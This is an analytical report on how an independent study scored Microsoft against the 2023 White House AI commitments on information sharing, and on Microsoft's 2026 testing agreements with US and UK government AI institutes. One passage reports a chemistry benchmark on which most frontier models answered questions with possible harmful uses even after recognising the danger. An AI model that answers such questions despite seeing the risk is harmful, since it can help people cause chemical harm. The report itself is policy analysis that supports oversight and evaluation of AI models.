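In the most thorough independent check on the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft a good score overall but a fail for sharing information with government. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. About 16 months later, Microsoft announced a testing agreement with the US government that would probably have earned it a pass.

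### How the scoring worked

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each based on the White House's wording. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, news stories and outside analysis. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and nothing if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

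The scoring required 480 decisions, one for each company on each indicator. Two of the researchers made all of them separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. This is less impressive than the "substantial agreement" Wang and colleagues call it, because two people answering at random, with about the same share of yes answers as the final scores, would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents. A gap of one or two indicators between companies therefore means little.

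Microsoft met 22 of the 30 indicators, or 73.3%. It came fourth, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%), and scored well above the average of 53.3%. An earlier version of the paper gives Microsoft 83.3% in the text but 73% in the table of scores, so the 83.3% looks like a mistake.

### Why Microsoft failed on government

Four of the indicators concern the pledge. In the table below, the numbers of companies come from the published paper, and the reasons come from the appendix to the earlier version.

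| Indicator | Companies that passed | Microsoft | Reason for Microsoft's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing with companies | 9 of 16 | Pass | Member of the FMF |
| Information sharing with government | 2 of 16 | Fail | No disclosed channel for information about Microsoft's own models |
| Forum or mechanism for information sharing | 16 of 16 | Pass | Member of the FMF and a NIST consortium |
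| Forum or mechanism shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | Pass | The FMF shares information "as desired" |

The federal government buys Microsoft's services, and Microsoft might well share information about risks when it supplies them. But Wang and colleagues found no public information about what Microsoft shared this way, and no separate channel for telling the government about its models. They also decided that testimony to Congress and investigations by regulators were not enough to earn the point.

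Microsoft's membership of NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium did not count as sharing with government either, because the researchers found no evidence that members gave NIST non-public information through it. NIST launched the consortium in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, according to The National (2026). The researchers' decision seems right, since a group that large is an unlikely place to disclose a working jailbreak. All 16 companies did get credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the consortium. In May 2026 NIST renamed it and gave it a new focus on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. It could still help to develop the shared standards that the pledge mentions.

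Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed. Each had signed a memorandum in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tested advanced models. These agreements let the institute examine the companies' models directly and assess their risks. Google, Amazon and Meta had no such agreement and failed along with Microsoft.

### How much the scores prove

Microsoft could easily have warned an American agency about state-backed hackers' use of AI without publishing anything, and the study cannot rule that out. The study is better evidence that Microsoft had no formal agreement like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute had announced those agreements without revealing anything dangerous, so Microsoft would have had little reason to hide a similar one.

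The study probably scored Microsoft too highly on sharing with other companies. Microsoft got two of its points for belonging to the FMF, but the FMF's members did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the researchers' cut-off. Wang and colleagues say in their appendix that a forum qualifies only if it restricts who can join and what members may do with the information. The FMF restricted who could join, but the only known limits on how members could use the information came with the 2025 agreement.

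Microsoft still deserved the point for sharing with companies, because by February 2024 it had given OpenAI unpublished information about state-backed hackers, though the researchers did not cite that case. The point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks is harder to defend, and without it Microsoft would have met two of the four indicators.

The researchers' score also depends on their focus on models that Microsoft had trained itself, such as Phi-4. In explaining why they failed Microsoft on government sharing, they refer to information about "Microsoft's models", and they set aside the OpenAI models that Microsoft offered on Azure. Excluding those models makes it easier to compare companies, but it leaves out much of what Microsoft knew about the risks of frontier models.

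This was arguably unfair to Microsoft, because the government could already test OpenAI's models under its agreement with OpenAI and gained little from hearing about the same models from a company that resold them. But OpenAI could not report what only Microsoft had seen, such as attacks on Azure customers or attempts to jailbreak Microsoft's own chatbot. The pledge's wording suggests that it covered whatever Microsoft learned about AI risks, which would include this information. Microsoft was best placed to share it, but the study did not test whether it did.

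MIT Technology Review published an earlier review on the first anniversary of the commitments. It relied on answers that six of the original seven companies, including Microsoft, gave to a journalist. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the review found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on red-teaming and watermarking.

### Microsoft's public reports

Wang and colleagues relied on Microsoft's October 2023 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit for six of the company's 22 passes. Those six covered protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, and marking AI-generated images. They did not cite the update for any of the indicators on information sharing. The update could not have earned the point for government sharing by itself, because it was public.

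The same problem applies to Microsoft's annual Responsible AI Transparency Report. The researchers used the 2024 edition to judge whether outside experts had red-teamed Microsoft's models. They failed Microsoft on that indicator because the report described building capacity for outside testing but did not make clear whether any had taken place. A later edition could help with the government indicator only if it described a private exchange with a government.

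The researchers do not mention the update on evaluation standards that Microsoft promised the White House for the end of 2023. They used only published documents, so this omission does not show that Microsoft broke its promise. Even if Microsoft delivered the update on time, an update on standards would be weak evidence of risk sharing.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment about six months after making it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Microsoft could use a similar page to say whether it had delivered the White House update, without revealing any weakness in a model.

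### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with two government bodies that test AI, one American and one British. The American body was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has since been renamed again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new name, and in late October FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the centre as "recently renamed".

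NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said they built on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, identified those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft therefore seems to have signed such an agreement about 20 months after its partner OpenAI, and almost three years after the pledge.

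The agreements let the government evaluate models before their release and study them afterwards. NIST said developers often gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. This is directly relevant to the pledge, which covers dangerous capabilities. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and some tests can be done in classified settings.

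Those evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's members come from agencies including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. CAISI's findings about a Microsoft model could therefore reach the officials who defend against weapons and cyberattacks, such as those at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security.

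Access to a model also lets evaluators look for flaws themselves instead of relying on Microsoft's judgment. This reduces the weakness in the pledge that the Shane Jones dispute exposed.

But a government can test a model without learning what its developer already knows about it. NIST said the agreements "support information-sharing", which is about as loose as "work toward". Microsoft said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it would work with the two bodies to test its frontier models and assess their safeguards, and with CAISI and NIST to develop methods, datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. Neither announcement mentions a duty to report jailbreaks, share Microsoft's own test results or warn the government about attacks on released products. Microsoft promised to "share what we learn" but did not say with whom.

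The agreement may also leave out many of the trust and safety risks in the pledge. The centre says it concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Sexual images of real people, the subject of Microsoft's Storm-2139 lawsuit, are very different from those examples. The FMF's agreement has much the same gap.

The British agreement is weaker evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes plans for joint research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. It calls for "two-way collaboration" between governments and companies but does not say that the institute will receive unreleased models or confidential information. Microsoft's announcement suggests that the work will include some testing of its models.

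Microsoft has a partial excuse for signing so late. In 2024 its own models were small, and the most capable models it sold were OpenAI's, which the government could get from OpenAI. By 2026 Microsoft was training large models itself, so it had more to offer evaluators. This does not explain why it would have waited to share information about attacks and jailbreaks, which it had been seeing since at least 2023.

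### What the public can learn from the testing

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time it announced the new agreements. This shows that the government actually uses such agreements, but it provides almost no evidence about Microsoft, whose agreement was new that day.

CAISI's published evaluations include several of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to NIST. The government is probably more open about those because it can test a publicly available foreign model without promising its developer confidentiality. An American company that hands over an unreleased model will usually want the results kept private, at least until launch.

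Joint work on testing methods is easier to publish. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, signed a research agreement with CAISI in 2025. In October 2026 it released a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop reported that Scale tested it on roughly 30 frontier models, which mostly answered the questions even when they identified the possible danger. Microsoft's work with CAISI on adversarial testing could produce something similar. That would help other companies, but it would not show what Microsoft had told the government about its own models.

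### The unpublished testing framework

A month after Microsoft's agreement, the government began a broader scheme that is even harder to check. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the scheme stems from a June 2026 executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

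Tucker (2026) reported in August in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details remained confidential. The White House finalized the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

It is unclear whether Microsoft takes part. Its agreement with CAISI came before the order, so it doesn't settle the question. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate framework for self-regulation with President Trump in September. That was probably the White House accord that six companies signed without Microsoft, but it doesn't settle the question either, because a company could presumably join one scheme and not the other.

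The reasons for keeping sensitive findings secret do not apply to the rules, just as they do not apply to the FMF's agreement. Unless the rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that joins must provide only a copy of its model, or also its own test results and warnings about misuse after release. They also cannot tell whether a company that has not joined refused or was never asked by the government. If Microsoft takes part, it could be sharing far more than the 2023 pledge required, and the public would have no way to give it credit.

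The companies meant to keep the pledge only until regulation replaced it, and Microsoft would have a weak case for arguing that the framework has done so. Lawfare argued that the framework works as a licensing system in practice, but the order says that it creates no licensing requirement. The framework is also voluntary, and its rules are unpublished.

### Whether Microsoft would pass now

The CAISI agreement would very probably turn Microsoft's fail on government sharing into a pass under Wang and colleagues' standard. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point by letting the same agency examine their models, and Microsoft has now agreed to do so too. If nothing else changed, Microsoft's total would rise to 23 of 30, or 76.7%. Google would gain the same point for its own agreement, so Microsoft would still be fourth.

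The British agreement probably would not have been enough without the American one, because the partners' announcements focus on research. The unpublished framework would earn no credit, because the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed.

This pass would have the same weakness as the points Microsoft received for joining the FMF, because it would reward an agreement without showing what Microsoft had shared under it. CAISI could provide better evidence by publishing a summary of its tests on a Microsoft model after release. NIST set a precedent when it publicly reported a joint pre-deployment evaluation by the American and British institutes.
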